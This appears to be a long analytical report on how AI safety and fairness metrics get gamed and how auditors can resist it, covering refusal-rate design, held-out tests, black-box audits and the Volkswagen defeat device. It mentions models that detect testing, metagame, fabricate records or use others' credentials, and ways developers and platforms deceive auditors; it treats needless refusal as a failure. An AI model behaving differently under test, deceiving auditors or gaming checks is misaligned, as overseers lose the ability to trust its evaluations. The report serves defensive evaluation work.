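A simple average of the four refusal rates rises by half a point whenever any one of them rises by two points. A developer who only wants a better average can therefore work on whichever category is easiest, even though two points mean about 1,200 more refusals per million queries for sexual content and ten for self-harm. Weighting by frequency alone would also be a mistake, because ten detailed answers about suicide methods may do more damage than 1,200 explicit stories. A good metric needs to weight categories by both frequency and severity, and the people who set the weights should give their reasons before they see any scores.

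### Counting needless refusals

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) concedes that "safer than its predecessor" only means that a model scored better on tests somebody built. According to the company, a safety test should measure whether the model did the right thing with a given input, and refusing is often the wrong thing to do. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports the company's example that a model could refuse every question about suicide, score well on refusals and never direct anyone to human help. The company counts turning away someone in crisis as a failure in its own right. Anthropic therefore wants developers to measure both how often a model helps with harmful requests and how often it turns away harmless ones.

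Refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests are harder to game as a pair than either is alone. Suppose a model rates how suspicious each request looks and refuses everything above a cut-off. It refuses 90% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. Its developer then lowers the cut-off, which takes no research, and the model refuses 98% of harmful requests and 30% of harmless ones. Someone who sees only the first number will think the model has become much better at recognising harm. To improve both numbers at once, the developer has to make the model better at telling the two kinds of request apart or train it on both sets of test prompts.

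A test for needless refusals needs harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones. If the harmless prompts are all about cooking and holidays, a model can refuse anything that mentions an explosive and still show no needless refusals. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* gives a better example, in which a model should withhold instructions for a cyberattack but still explain how an organisation can defend against one. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that likewise pairs harmful requests with harmless ones about the same type of harm.

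Artificial Analysis then combines the two rates into a weighted average that favours refusals, which partly undoes the benefit of measuring both. Suppose refusals carried two-thirds of the weight (an invented figure). A model that refused everything would score 67. A model that refused 60% of harmful requests and answered 75% of harmless ones would score 65, even though only this model distinguishes between the two kinds of request. The firm can reasonably defend its weighting because the index covers only harms that almost everybody condemns and that have no legitimate use, but a buyer should still ask for the two rates separately.

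Testers also need to decide what counts as one result. According to Business Standard, Anthropic recommends failing a whole conversation if the model gives any inappropriate reply. If 2% of replies are bad and the failures are independent, a model passes 98% of single replies but only about 82% of ten-reply conversations. Real attackers escalate gradually, so failures probably cluster in the later replies, which single-message tests don't cover.

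Safety metrics that are harder to game also make grading harder. A program can count refusals, but a person or, increasingly, another AI model has to judge whether a reply to someone in distress was appropriate. An AI judge may pass a reply that contains harmful information because it also contains a warning. Manheim makes a similar point about human judgement, which can catch what a crude number misses but encourages people to try to please the judge. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* asks testers to compare AI graders with human experts, report how often they agree, and avoid letting a model grade itself or related models.

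The same guidance suggests at least 1,000 different items for simple tests and 100 for complicated conversations. One hundred is rather low for a close decision. If a model's true failure rate is 10%, a test of 100 conversations has a standard error of three percentage points, so a developer who runs the test a few times could easily get a flattering result.

### Four defences and their costs

Once a metric measures the right thing, its designer can make it harder to game. Manheim discusses secrecy, randomisation, diversification and specification after the fact as ways to do this, and each has drawbacks.

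Keeping a metric secret works because people can't game what they don't know. They still need to know the goal so that they have something to work towards. For example, a developer might know that a customer will test whether a model helps with fraud, but not which prompts the customer will use. Secrecy becomes less effective with repeated use, as people work out from their results what the metric measures. Officials who are judged on the results may leak the details, and the people being tested may reasonably think the secrecy is unfair.

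The case for keeping some tests secret within a company is also strong. In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, the pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist criticises the process described in Anthropic's system card for Claude 4. The company ran the same tests on many snapshots of the model during training and used the results to guide that training. It seemed to follow an unwritten rule of continuing until the model passed enough of the tests. Even if nobody cheats, any model released that way will pass most of the tests, whether or not it is safe, because passing is the condition for release. A company could avoid this problem by keeping one set of tests from the team that trains the model and using it only at the end. The team would lose useful feedback, and the company would have to write a new set if the model failed.

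With randomisation, participants know the possible components of a metric but not which ones will count. Suppose a test could cover 16 policy areas but always uses the same four. A developer can fix its model's behaviour in those four and ignore the rest. If the tester instead draws four areas at random after the developer submits its model, on average only one of the fixed areas will come up, and the chance that all four do is 1 in 1,820. But the draw also makes the result depend partly on luck, so an honest developer whose one weak area comes up will look worse than an equally safe competitor whose weak area doesn't. Random weights also reflect the designer's priorities less closely than deliberately chosen ones.

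Diversification means using several metrics, so that a developer who raises one in a way that reduces safety will probably lower another. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes how the company combines three kinds of evidence. It runs fixed tests on known problems, monitors models during training and real work, and gives "auditor" agents a lot of computing power to search for ways to make a model misbehave. The auditors have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacement records for lost data, and OpenAI turns such findings into new fixed tests.

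Different kinds of evidence can correct one another. Surprisingly, OpenAI found that models prone to "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the test itself) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often a model would misbehave.

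Each extra metric, though, needs its own pre-gaming, and several metrics are no better than one if the same trick works on all of them. Manheim observes that adding exam subjects does nothing about pupils who cheat in every exam. OpenAI's three sources use different methods, but OpenAI collects all three, so they protect much better against unintentional blind spots than against a company that wants a good result. Variety can even make gaming easier. In Wang and colleagues' published results, four measures had four different winners, so a developer free to choose a measure afterwards could pick the one it won. Using several metrics only helps if somebody names them in advance and the developer has to report them all.

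An evaluator using specification after the fact sets part of the metric once the results are in. For example, a regulator could collect results in ten areas and announce beforehand that it will discount any that look gamed, which gives developers less reason to game them. Manheim would limit this to part of the metric, such as the weights, because choosing all of it late tends to justify decisions already made. The method also delays feedback and gives the evaluator discretion that it may abuse, though a random draw that everyone agrees on beforehand can remove some of that discretion. Choosing the weights late is a defence against gaming when an outside evaluator does it, but a developer that does the same with its own results is reporting selectively.

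### Publishing a test or keeping it secret

The argument for publishing safety tests is that outsiders can then check them. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, complained that the UK's AI Safety Institute had reported results for five models without naming them. Outsiders also couldn't corroborate the checks that METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators made on models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues responded with a public suite of five benchmarks, which they ran on 24 models. Standard public tests make it harder for a developer to report only the tests its models do well on. Selective reporting was a problem at the time. Researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks since 2018, but evaluations of the leading models had used only 12 by March 2024.

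But a public test also shows developers what to optimise. In the Japanese case, Meta's staff needed only the regulators' search terms to clean up the results. Developers may also train on a test by accident, because published prompts end up on the internet and from there in training data. Business Standard reports that Anthropic recommends new and varied test data for this reason. Yet Anthropic also asks testers to release enough information, such as open code and data, for a third party to reproduce their results. It's hard to do both fully, since anyone who has the complete test can train on it.

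Much of the dispute goes away if the tester publishes the method and holds back the prompts. Outsiders can argue about whether the definition of harm is sensible, the grading too lenient and the sample large enough without seeing any live prompts. The tester can release old prompts after replacing them, so people can check whether they matched the description. Keeping some prompts back also allows a comparison between public and held-out results. But somebody has to pay for new prompts every round, and scores from different rounds are harder to compare. As Manheim notes about school exams, knowing the usual types of question is an advantage even when the questions are new. Still, a developer that trains on the usual types of harmful request, rather than on particular prompts, is likely to make its model somewhat safer.

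Keeping a test secret helps prevent gaming only if it is kept secret from the organisation being tested. A developer that writes its own test and keeps it private may keep the prompts out of other companies' training data and may make jailbreaks harder to write. But the developer can still train on the prompts, and nobody else can check. When a company reports results for its own product, private tests are therefore often worse than public ones unless an independent party holds them.

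### Averages and minimum thresholds

A league table rewards every extra point, including those a developer can get only by doing something strange to its model. Manheim suggests using a metric as a standard to meet rather than a quantity to maximise. A developer that gains nothing by going from 95% to 99% has less reason to make its model refuse everything. The drawback is that limits tend to become targets. When regulators capped airline crews' working hours, airlines began scheduling crews as close to the cap as they could, and Manheim thinks some crews may now be more overworked than before.

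An assessment that uses several metrics also needs a rule for combining them. The proposed AI Deployment Authorisation Score, which would help decide whether a developer may deploy an AI system, sets a floor for every dimension. Suppose the floor is 70 and a system scores 95, 95, 95, 95 and 40. Its average of 84 would pass if only the average had to reach 70, but the system fails because the 40 is below the floor. Even if the weakest score were zero, the average would still be 76. With a floor for each dimension, the developer has to fix the weakest part of the system, and improving the four good parts doesn't help it pass. A regulator can apply the same rule across versions of a system by counting only the worst version.

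The minimum rule also has weaknesses. Whoever defines the dimensions can hide a bad score by merging it with good ones. If the 40 and two of the 95s are averaged into a single dimension, it scores 77 and the system passes. The rule can also fail honest developers' systems when the measurements are noisy. Suppose a system's true score is 72 on all five dimensions and each measurement has a standard error of two points. If the errors are independent, the system has an 84% chance of clearing the floor on any one dimension but only a 42% chance of clearing it on all five. Its developer will be tempted to keep testing until it passes. Larger samples and a fixed number of attempts would help, but lowering the floor would not.

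A more basic problem with the Deployment Authorisation Score is that it defines two of its dimensions as amounts of harm but requires them, like the others, to exceed a floor. Under a literal reading, a system could fail for causing too little harm. The rule only makes sense if those two scales are reversed, for instance by subtracting each harm score from 100. A system with a harm score of 10 would then get 90 and pass.

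## When a passing score can guarantee a limit on harm

A minimum threshold protects people only if a passing score means that harm is low, and usually nobody can show that it does. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) works out one case in which a pass guarantees a ceiling on harm, whatever the measured organisation does within the rules to improve its score. The case is narrow, but it shows fairly exactly what an auditor would need to know.

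The organisation being measured here is an online platform that recommends content. The harm is the share of its recommendations to a protected group, such as children, that are harmful. Ofcom, the UK's online-safety regulator, has already proposed that platforms collect safety metrics when they test changes to their recommender systems.

### Swapping one version for another

The auditor's classifier scores every item from 0 (looks harmless) to 1 (looks harmful). The platform's overall score, which we call the direct metric, is the average over everything it shows, weighted by how often it shows each item. The platform passes if this average stays within a budget the auditor announced beforehand.

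A platform can often present the same harmful content in many versions, by changing a video's caption or thumbnail or by paraphrasing a post. Each version harms a child who sees it equally, but the classifier might give one version 0.95 and another 0.15. By switching to the second, the platform improves its score without protecting anyone. This is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law.

To deal with this, the auditor sorts items into semantic classes, which are sets of versions that the auditor treats as equivalent in meaning. The auditor publishes the kinds of change that count (such as respelling or paraphrase), the features that must stay the same, and how confident a reviewer must be that two versions match. Items belong to the same class if a chain of accepted pairs connects them. Burnat and Davidson build an example class from HateCheck, a public set of test cases for hate-speech detectors.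 The class contains four sentences that express hatred of women, each with a different verb. A threat against women would not belong in that class, because it does more than express hatred.

A good metric should then have two properties. The first is manipulation invariance, which means that the score depends only on how much exposure each class gets and stays the same when the platform swaps versions within a class. The second is certification. A metric certifies a limit on harm if, for every mix of content the platform could show,

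harmful exposure ≤ γ × score + β,

where γ and β are fixed numbers. Every metric passes this test if β is 1, since harmful exposure can't exceed 100%. The limit is useful only if the numbers are small enough to rule something out and the auditor commits to them before the platform responds.

### Why every version gets the highest score in its class

The direct metric is not manipulation invariant if two versions in the same class have different scores. Suppose one platform shows only the higher-scoring version and another shows only the lower-scoring one. Both give all their exposure to the same class, so an invariant metric would have to score them equally. But the direct metric gives each platform the score of the version it shows, so the platforms' scores differ.

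Burnat and Davidson's fix, the semantic envelope, gives every item the highest score that any version in its class received, so swapping one version for another in the same class does not change the score.

The envelope is the least severe repair that gives all versions in a class the same score and never lowers a score that the classifier assigned. Giving every item on the platform a score of 1 would also stop the swapping, but it would be far more severe than necessary. To see why no permitted repair is less severe than the envelope, suppose a class has two versions that scored 0.95 and 0.15. The first must keep at least 0.95 because the repair may not lower it, and the second must have the same score as the first. Both therefore need at least 0.95, and the envelope gives them exactly that. The same argument works for a class of any size.

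An auditor could instead use the class average, which would be 0.55 here. That also stops the swapping and is more lenient on the platform, but it lowers the score of a version that the classifier had correctly recognised as dangerous. A platform could also lower the average by persuading the auditor to add bland versions to the class, whereas adding versions can never lower the maximum. With the envelope, however, if the classifier misreads one version of a harmless post as harmful, every version of that post gets the bad score.

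### From a score to a ceiling on harm

With the envelope in place, Burnat and Davidson prove that

H* ≤ M/α + η.

- H* is the true harmful exposure, the share of what the platform shows that really is harmful.
- M is the platform's overall score under the envelope.
- α measures how well the classifier covers the harmful classes. The auditor takes the highest score in each class labelled harmful, and α is the smallest of these.
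- η allows for labelling mistakes. It is an upper limit on the share of exposure that any platform strategy could put on items whose true harm differs from the label on their class.

Every item in a class labelled harmful has an envelope score of at least α. If such classes make up a share h of what the platform shows, they add at least α × h to its score, so h can't be more than M/α. Any harmful items in classes that the auditor wrongly labelled harmless account for at most η of the exposure. The ceiling is therefore M/α + η.

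This argument holds regardless of the platform's goals. Other formal work on Goodhart's law provides weaker guarantees. For example, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study what happens to a goal on average as someone pushes a metric ever higher, and their result depends on the distribution of the gap between the metric and the goal.

### A worked catalogue

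Burnat and Davidson illustrate the result with an invented catalogue of ten items. Four are harmless, and the other six are the original and disguised versions of three harmful items. The last column shows each item's value to the platform, for instance in viewing time. For harmful items, it shows the value of the disguised version, which is slightly higher than the original's.

| Class | Score of original | Score of disguised version | Envelope score | Value to platform |
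|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless 1 | 0.05 | none | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Harmless 2 | 0.08 | none | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Harmless 3 | 0.10 | none | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| Harmless 4 | 0.14 | none | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| Harmful 1 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Harmful 2 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Harmful 3 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

Suppose the budget is 0.10 and the auditor uses the direct metric. The platform does best by showing only the disguised version of Harmful 2, which scores exactly 0.10. The platform passes, even though everything it shows is harmful. Under the envelope, the same item scores 0.85. The platform then does best within the budget by showing only Harmless 3, which reduces harmful exposure to zero.

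At a budget of 0.20, a platform under the direct metric switches to the disguised version of Harmful 1 and again shows only harmful content. Under the envelope, it does best with about 92.6% Harmless 4 and 7.4% Harmful 1, which uses the full budget and gives a harmful exposure of 0.074. The worst-covered harmful class has a top score of 0.85 and the catalogue contains no labelling mistakes, so the guaranteed ceiling on harmful exposure is 0.20/0.85 = 0.235.

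The zero and the 0.074 are the results for a platform that maximises value. A platform that instead maximised harmful content could show more of it and still pass by mixing Harmful 2 with Harmless 1, the item that uses the least of the budget.

| Budget | Harm under direct metric, platform maximises value | Harm under envelope, platform maximises value | Most harm that can pass under envelope | Guaranteed ceiling |
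|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100% | 0% | 6.25% | 11.8% |
| 0.15 | 100% | 1.2% | 12.5% | 17.6% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 7.4% | 18.75% | 23.5% |

The ceiling is higher than the worst real case because the proof leaves out the part of the budget that harmless content uses. An auditor who announces a budget of 0.10 should therefore promise the public that harmful exposure will be at most 11.8%, even though a profit-seeking platform would show no harmful content.

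The direct metric also guarantees a ceiling on harm, but at a budget of 0.20 that ceiling is too high to limit anything. The lowest score of any harmful version is 0.10, so the ceiling is 0.20/0.10 = 2, or 200% of exposure. Class averages give a ceiling of 42.1%, and the platform chooses 14.6% harmful content. The platform has good reason to prefer the direct metric, since moving to the envelope at this budget reduces the value it gets from its recommendations by about 18%.

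The difference depends on how well the disguises work. In 500 random catalogues with effective disguises, average harmful exposure at a budget of 0.20 was 100% under the direct metric and 11.6% under the envelope. In a catalogue built from HateCheck sentences, the best-disguised harmful versions still scored 0.368, and harmful exposure was 47.2% under the direct metric and 17.2% under the envelope.

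### When the guarantee is empty

The guarantee can fail if the classifier barely recognises even one harmful class, because α is the smallest of the top scores. Suppose no version of one harmful class scores above 0.05. At a budget of 0.20, the ceiling is 0.20/0.05 = 4, or 400%, which sets no limit at all. A platform that showed only that class would indeed pass with 100% harmful content, since it would score at most 0.05.

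Burnat and Davidson recommend that auditors publish the top score of every harmful class, exclude the weak classes from the overall guarantee, and report them as uncertified until the classifier improves. That is honest, but the remaining guarantee doesn't cover the content the classifier is worst at detecting.

Strict rules about what counts as equivalent can also make the guarantee nearly meaningless. In a smaller catalogue, Burnat and Davidson raised the confidence that reviewers needed before merging two versions from 0.70 to 0.90. A disguised version with a score of 0.10 was then split off into its own class, and α fell from 0.85 to 0.10. Looser rules keep such versions in their original class but may merge items that aren't equally harmful, especially when a long chain of plausible pairs connects them. Those mistakes must then be counted in η.

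η is probably the hardest number to establish. An auditor might find that annotators agree with the published labels on 99% of items and be tempted to set η at 0.01. But the platform decides how often to show each item. Suppose the auditor has labelled a class of 100 versions harmless, and one of them is harmful. The platform can show that one version every time. Harmful exposure is then 100%, and η would have to be 1 to allow for it. An average agreement rate would be informative if the platform spread its exposure evenly, but a platform that is trying to game the metric will look for the exceptions.

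One solution is to check every item individually, so that η is zero. Burnat and Davidson also let an auditor establish a maximum error probability for each item. If that maximum is 0.18 and α is 0.90, the ceiling at a budget of 0.20 is 0.20/0.90 + 0.18 = 0.402.

This second method works only if the platform can't tell which labels are wrong, but a platform knows its own content well and can read the published labels. A single wrong label may be enough for the platform, and if each of 20 items has an independent 1% chance of being mislabeled, there is an 18% chance that at least one is.

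Checking the labels also takes longer than Burnat and Davidson's estimate suggests. They propose at least three annotations per item, which takes about an hour for 20 items at one judgement a minute. But even if all three annotators agree with the label, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is 63%. Lowering that limit to 18% takes 16 unanimous annotations per item, or more than five hours for all 20 items.

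### What the guarantee leaves out

All of these catalogues use invented scores and values, including the one with real HateCheck sentences. Burnat and Davidson also checked their results by computer, in one case by going through 53,130 possible mixes of content. These checks confirm the mathematics for those catalogues, but they don't show how large α or η would be on a real platform. Nobody has yet used Burnat and Davidson's labelling procedure in a real audit.

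The guarantee also assumes that the published protocol is fixed, but in practice platforms would lobby over what counts as equivalent and how large the budget should be. The guarantee covers only versions that the auditor has listed or could generate from the published kinds of change, so it doesn't apply when a platform invents a new kind of disguise. This seems to me the most serious gap, since a language model can produce new wordings much faster than people can classify them.

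A tester could apply the basic idea to refusals by grouping each harmful request with its known rephrasings and giving the whole group the model's worst result. A developer then couldn't raise the score by fixing only the plainest wording. But the tester would still need to know how often people make each request, and users will always find wordings that nobody listed.

### When the platform can change its model after the audit

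Burnat and Davidson assume that the auditor knows what the platform really shows and how often. Many outside auditors have only black-box access, meaning they can send inputs to a model and read the outputs but can't look inside it. They can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) examines what such an audit can guarantee if the platform may replace its model afterwards.

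In their set-up, the platform first declares what type of model it uses, such as decision trees. The auditor then sends queries, choosing each one in the light of earlier answers if that helps. After the audit, the platform may switch to any other model of the declared type that gives the same answers to the audited queries. (If those answers changed, the auditor could catch the switch by asking again.)

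The metric is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups in the share of people who receive a favourable decision, such as a loan. It ranges from −1 to 1. Godinot and colleagues measure the uncertainty left after an audit as the largest possible difference in this gap between two models that both fit the answers the auditor received. This uncertainty is therefore at most 2.

If the declared type is so flexible that it can produce any pattern of decisions, the answer about one person reveals nothing about the next. The remaining uncertainty is then exactly

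2 − (share of the first group audited + share of the second group audited).

If an auditor queries 10% of each of two groups, one of 300 people and one of 700, the uncertainty is 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. Reducing it to 0.1 would mean querying 95% of each group. The formula contains only the number of people audited in each group, so a carefully chosen sample can do no better than a random one with the same numbers from each group. Godinot and colleagues call this theorem "No need to aim".

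A random sample can still give a good estimate of the gap in the model that the auditor tested, but it provides almost no information about the model that replaces it. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), which proposes a more efficient way to audit the fairness of language models, acknowledges that its bounds are similarly limited to the chosen metric and test distribution at one point in time.

Real models can't produce every pattern of answers, but the closer a model comes to doing so, the less an audit can guarantee. Godinot and colleagues show this with a "dictionary" model that stores a limited number of answers and outputs "no" for everyone else. If it can store only ten answers, then in a population split into groups of 300 and 700, the uncertainty is at most 10/300 + 10/700, or about 0.05, before the auditor asks any questions. But when the dictionary could store answers for more than about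 70% of a simulated population of 1,000, the best audit of 100 people guaranteed no more than a random one.

Many modern models can memorise arbitrary training answers and still predict well elsewhere. Godinot and colleagues conclude that no method of auditing these models does better than random sampling either. Their proof is less complete than the one for fully flexible models, because it gives a lower limit on the uncertainty but doesn't show that a random audit reaches it.

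They also tested four families of fairly simple models, from linear models to boosted decision trees, in about 500 configurations. The datasets covered students' exam results, criminal defendants and adults' incomes, and each audit examined 10% of a dataset. Models that were better at fitting arbitrary answers left more uncertainty, in some cases close to the maximum of 2. But on the two larger datasets, the configurations that predicted best were mostly easy to audit, and an honest platform that only wants accurate predictions would probably choose one of those.

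A dishonest platform can choose a configuration that is hard to audit, and in most cases doing so lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Godinot and colleagues therefore argue that regulators need either more than black-box access or certificates that platforms must produce and auditors can check with little effort.

The proofs cover yes-or-no decisions and differences between groups, so they don't directly apply to a refusal rate, but the underlying problem is the same. If an auditor tests 400 prompts out of a million and the developer may switch to any model that agrees on those 400, the refusal rate on the other 999,600 could be almost anything. Most developers don't want to make such a switch, but a guarantee has to hold for those that do.

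### When the platform gives the auditor false answers

A platform that recognises an auditor's queries can change a few answers instead of using a second model. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) shows how few changes are enough. In an audit of 400 people, 200 from each group, changing one decision moves the parity gap by 1/200, or 0.005, so a platform that is 0.01 over the limit can pass by changing two answers.

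An auditor could compare the platform's answers with independent knowledge of what they should be. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proves that this gives no protection if the platform has the same knowledge, because it can then pick answers that look both fair and plausible. Knowledge that only the auditor has helps more. In the paper's experiments, the auditor held a secret set of correctly labelled examples and became suspicious when the platform made too many errors on it.

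For the easy task of recognising whether a person in a photograph is smiling, the unfairness a platform could hide shrank towards zero as the auditor used more examples. In the other three cases, the platform could still hide some unfairness even when the auditor used thousands of examples. Honest models make many mistakes on harder tasks, and false answers are hard to tell apart from ordinary mistakes.

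Another defence is to hide which answers the auditor will check. In the 2026 protocol, the platform must commit to answers for a large set of cases, and the auditor then uses cryptography to retrieve some of them without revealing which. Meta's method in Japan, where staff cleaned up the results of searches regulators were known to run, would be much less effective against such an audit. The auditor also includes a few "canaries", cases for which it already knows the platform's real answer.

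Hiding the queries raised the chance of catching a cheating platform from 68% to 90% on the data about criminal defendants, with race as the protected attribute and 50 canaries. It roughly doubled the chance in many of the other tests, but on a very unbalanced hate-speech dataset the chance rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

These gains assume that the platform cheats cautiously. In the test with defendants, the platform wanted to hide half of its unfairness, but it didn't know which cases counted, so it removed all the unfairness from its committed answers to be safer. A bolder platform could remove only half and accept roughly even odds of passing. By the same formula, its chance of being caught would be no higher than in an ordinary audit. Hiding the queries would still have made cheating much less reliable.

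Black-box tests can also miss harm even when nobody changes any answers, if the harmful behaviour is rare in the test and common in real use. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car tested with hardly any snow and then sold in a snowy region. Suppose a condition that triggers harmful behaviour occurs in one test in 10,000 but in one real use in ten. The chance that it never occurs in 1,000 random tests is 90%, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about 30,000 tests.

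Srivastava also considers an auditor with access to the model's internals, and calculates that about 62,000 samples would be enough to estimate the real risk to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. This assumes a probe that detects the trigger condition correctly 90% of the time. But this auditor can also sample from real use, which the black-box auditor can't, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of looking inside the model.

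An auditor may miss gaming even with access to the code and training data. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) describes developers who train many equally accurate models and keep the one whose results suit them. An auditor who retrains the chosen model from the disclosed code and data will get the same model and find nothing wrong. To detect the selection, the auditor needs a plan, filed before training began, stating which models the developer would try and how it would choose among them.

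## Indicators that a safety metric is being gamed

Outsiders can rarely prove much about a system that its developer is free to change, but indicators of gaming can often show them that a reported number looks wrong. That is a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove gaming, because every indicator can also flag an honest organisation.

### Public tests and held-out tests

A developer that trains its model on published test prompts will usually improve its score on those prompts more than on similar ones the model has never seen. A tester can therefore run the model on both sets and compare the failure rates. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20 of 1,000 public prompts and to 50 of 1,000 held-out prompts. The failure rates are 2% and 5%, a gap of three percentage points. To find out whether luck could explain the gap, the tester pools the two sets, which gives an overall failure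 rate of 70/2,000, or 3.5%, and works out how much the gap would vary if that rate applied to both:

standard error = √(0.035 × 0.965 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) = 0.0082

z = 0.03 / 0.0082 = 3.7

Chance alone would produce a gap this large, in either direction, about once in 4,000 comparisons, so the tester can rule it out for practical purposes. With the same failure rates but only 100 prompts in each set, z would be 1.2, which is too weak to justify any accusation against a developer.

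Even a z-score of 3.7 doesn't prove deliberate gaming. The developer may have trained on the public prompts by accident, or the held-out prompts may be harder.

The best way to avoid that second problem is to write one large pool of prompts, split it at random and publish half. Any difference in difficulty is then due to chance, which z already accounts for. MLCommons, an industry consortium, divides the 24,000 prompts of its AILuminate safety benchmark into a practice test and an official test, and keeps the official one private. MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes the practice test as broadly similar to the official one in statistical performance, which a gap test requires.

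In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guardrail models, which screen requests before they reach a chatbot. The most accurate overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. Young suggests that the model may have seen the public prompts in training. That is possible, but part of the drop is probably due to the new prompts being harder. Just over half of them disguised a harmful request as research or business, and all ten models did worse on the new set.

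Differences between models are more informative. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B dropped only 6.5 points on the same prompts, compared with 57.2 for Qwen3Guard-8B. A tester can subtract other models' typical drop from the tested model's drop, but this would hide the gaming if every developer had trained on the same public prompts.

Gaps also appear when the visible tests cover too little. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), 5.6% to 18.8% of the AI-written programs that passed all the visible tests failed hidden ones, depending on the method. One program for checking web addresses passed every visible test but mishandled addresses with many subdomains, which none of those tests included.

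Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, checked whether comparing a model's scores on public and held-out cases would reveal cheating. Their benchmark tests medical advice on 1,100 tasks, and they published some of the cases and held back the rest. They deliberately built two cheating systems, one with the public cases in its prompt and the other fine-tuned on them. Both scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the held-out ones. None of the real models showed this pattern.

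The researchers' conclusion that overfitting is easy to detect is fair for crude memorisation, but a developer that trained on reworded versions of a tenth of the public cases would leave a much smaller gap between public and held-out scores. They also report a correlation of 0.95 between models' public and held-out scores. This does not rule out overfitting, because the correlation would be just as high if every developer had gained ten points on the public cases by training on them.

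If a gap appears, the tester should first repeat the comparison with new prompts written to the same specification. If the gap persists, the held-out result is the better estimate of how often the model fails, whatever the cause, and the developer should explain what the model's training data contained. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that no single method detects every kind of contamination, so a search of that data can miss some. It recommends recording what kind of overlap the search looked for (exact copies or paraphrases, for example), the method's false-alarm rate, and the time between the test's publication and the model's training-data cutoff.

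### Announced and unannounced tests

An organisation that knows when and how it will be tested can behave better during the test. Comparing the same measurement taken with and without warning can reveal this.

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted three diesel cars with portable equipment and measured their emissions on ordinary roads. One car emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the US standard allowed and another 5 to 20 times, although both met the standard in a California state laboratory. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies both as Volkswagens. The cars' software recognised an official test from cues such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure, and switched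 on the full emission controls only then, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, reports that neither the manufacturer's routine follow-up tests nor the regulator's spot checks had found a problem. The gap between laboratory and road results did not prove cheating alone, because diesel cars and vans that had passed laboratory tests emitted on average 2.3 times the legal limits in real driving, according to ICCT, the research group that commissioned the road tests. But it gave regulators a reason to demand an explanation, and Volkswagen then admitted what the software did, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. About 590,000 affected vehicles were sold in the United States, according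 to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

A tester could run a similar comparison on an AI system by splitting a pool of prompts at random, then sending half from an account the developer knows is the tester's and half from an ordinary customer account without warning. The calculation is the same as for public and held-out prompts. It's better to run both tests on the same day, because the developer may update its model between them. Some developers give approved testers access with fewer filters, which should make results from the known account look worse, so a gap in that direction is no cause for concern.

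The unannounced test also has to look different from the announced one. Volkswagen's software responded to the driving pattern of an emissions test, so it didn't need advance notice of the date. An AI developer could similarly watch for a tester's standard prompts, and some models detect on their own that they are probably being tested. If announced and unannounced results still differ after the tester has accounted for updates and filters, later tests should be unannounced, and the developer should explain how its system treats the tester's account.

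### Tested and released systems

A tester can also send the same prompts to the version that the developer submitted for testing and to the version that customers get. Because the prompts are identical, only those on which the two versions differ carry any information. Suppose that, out of 1,000 prompts, both versions fail on 15, only the submitted version fails on 5, and only the customer version fails on 30. The failure rates are 2% and 4.5%. If the versions were equally safe, the 35 disagreements should split about evenly, so the tester calculates

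z = (30 − 5) / √(30 + 5) = 4.2

Two separate sets of 1,000 prompts with the same failure rates would give a z of only 3.2. Reusing the prompts makes the comparison more sensitive and requires no extra testing.

Differences of this kind are common. Wu and colleagues tested some medical AI products automatically through the API and also by hand, using about a tenth of their benchmark for the hand tests. Wherever both results were available, the products scored lower when tested by hand. The researchers caution that they ran the two tests on different dates, and a product may also add its own instructions or use an older model than the one available through the API.

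When a developer tests a different version of a model from the one people use, customers are affected whether or not the developer meant to game the metric. In both cases, the developer should publish a score for the version people use, and state the model version, instructions and filters behind every score. Gaming is the more likely explanation if the developer built the submitted version for the test, as Meta did when it tuned a version of Llama 4 to appeal to voters on a leaderboard.

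### Claimed risk and later incidents

Once a system is in use, people can compare the harm it causes with the harm its developer predicted. Bank supervisors have a formal rule for doing this.

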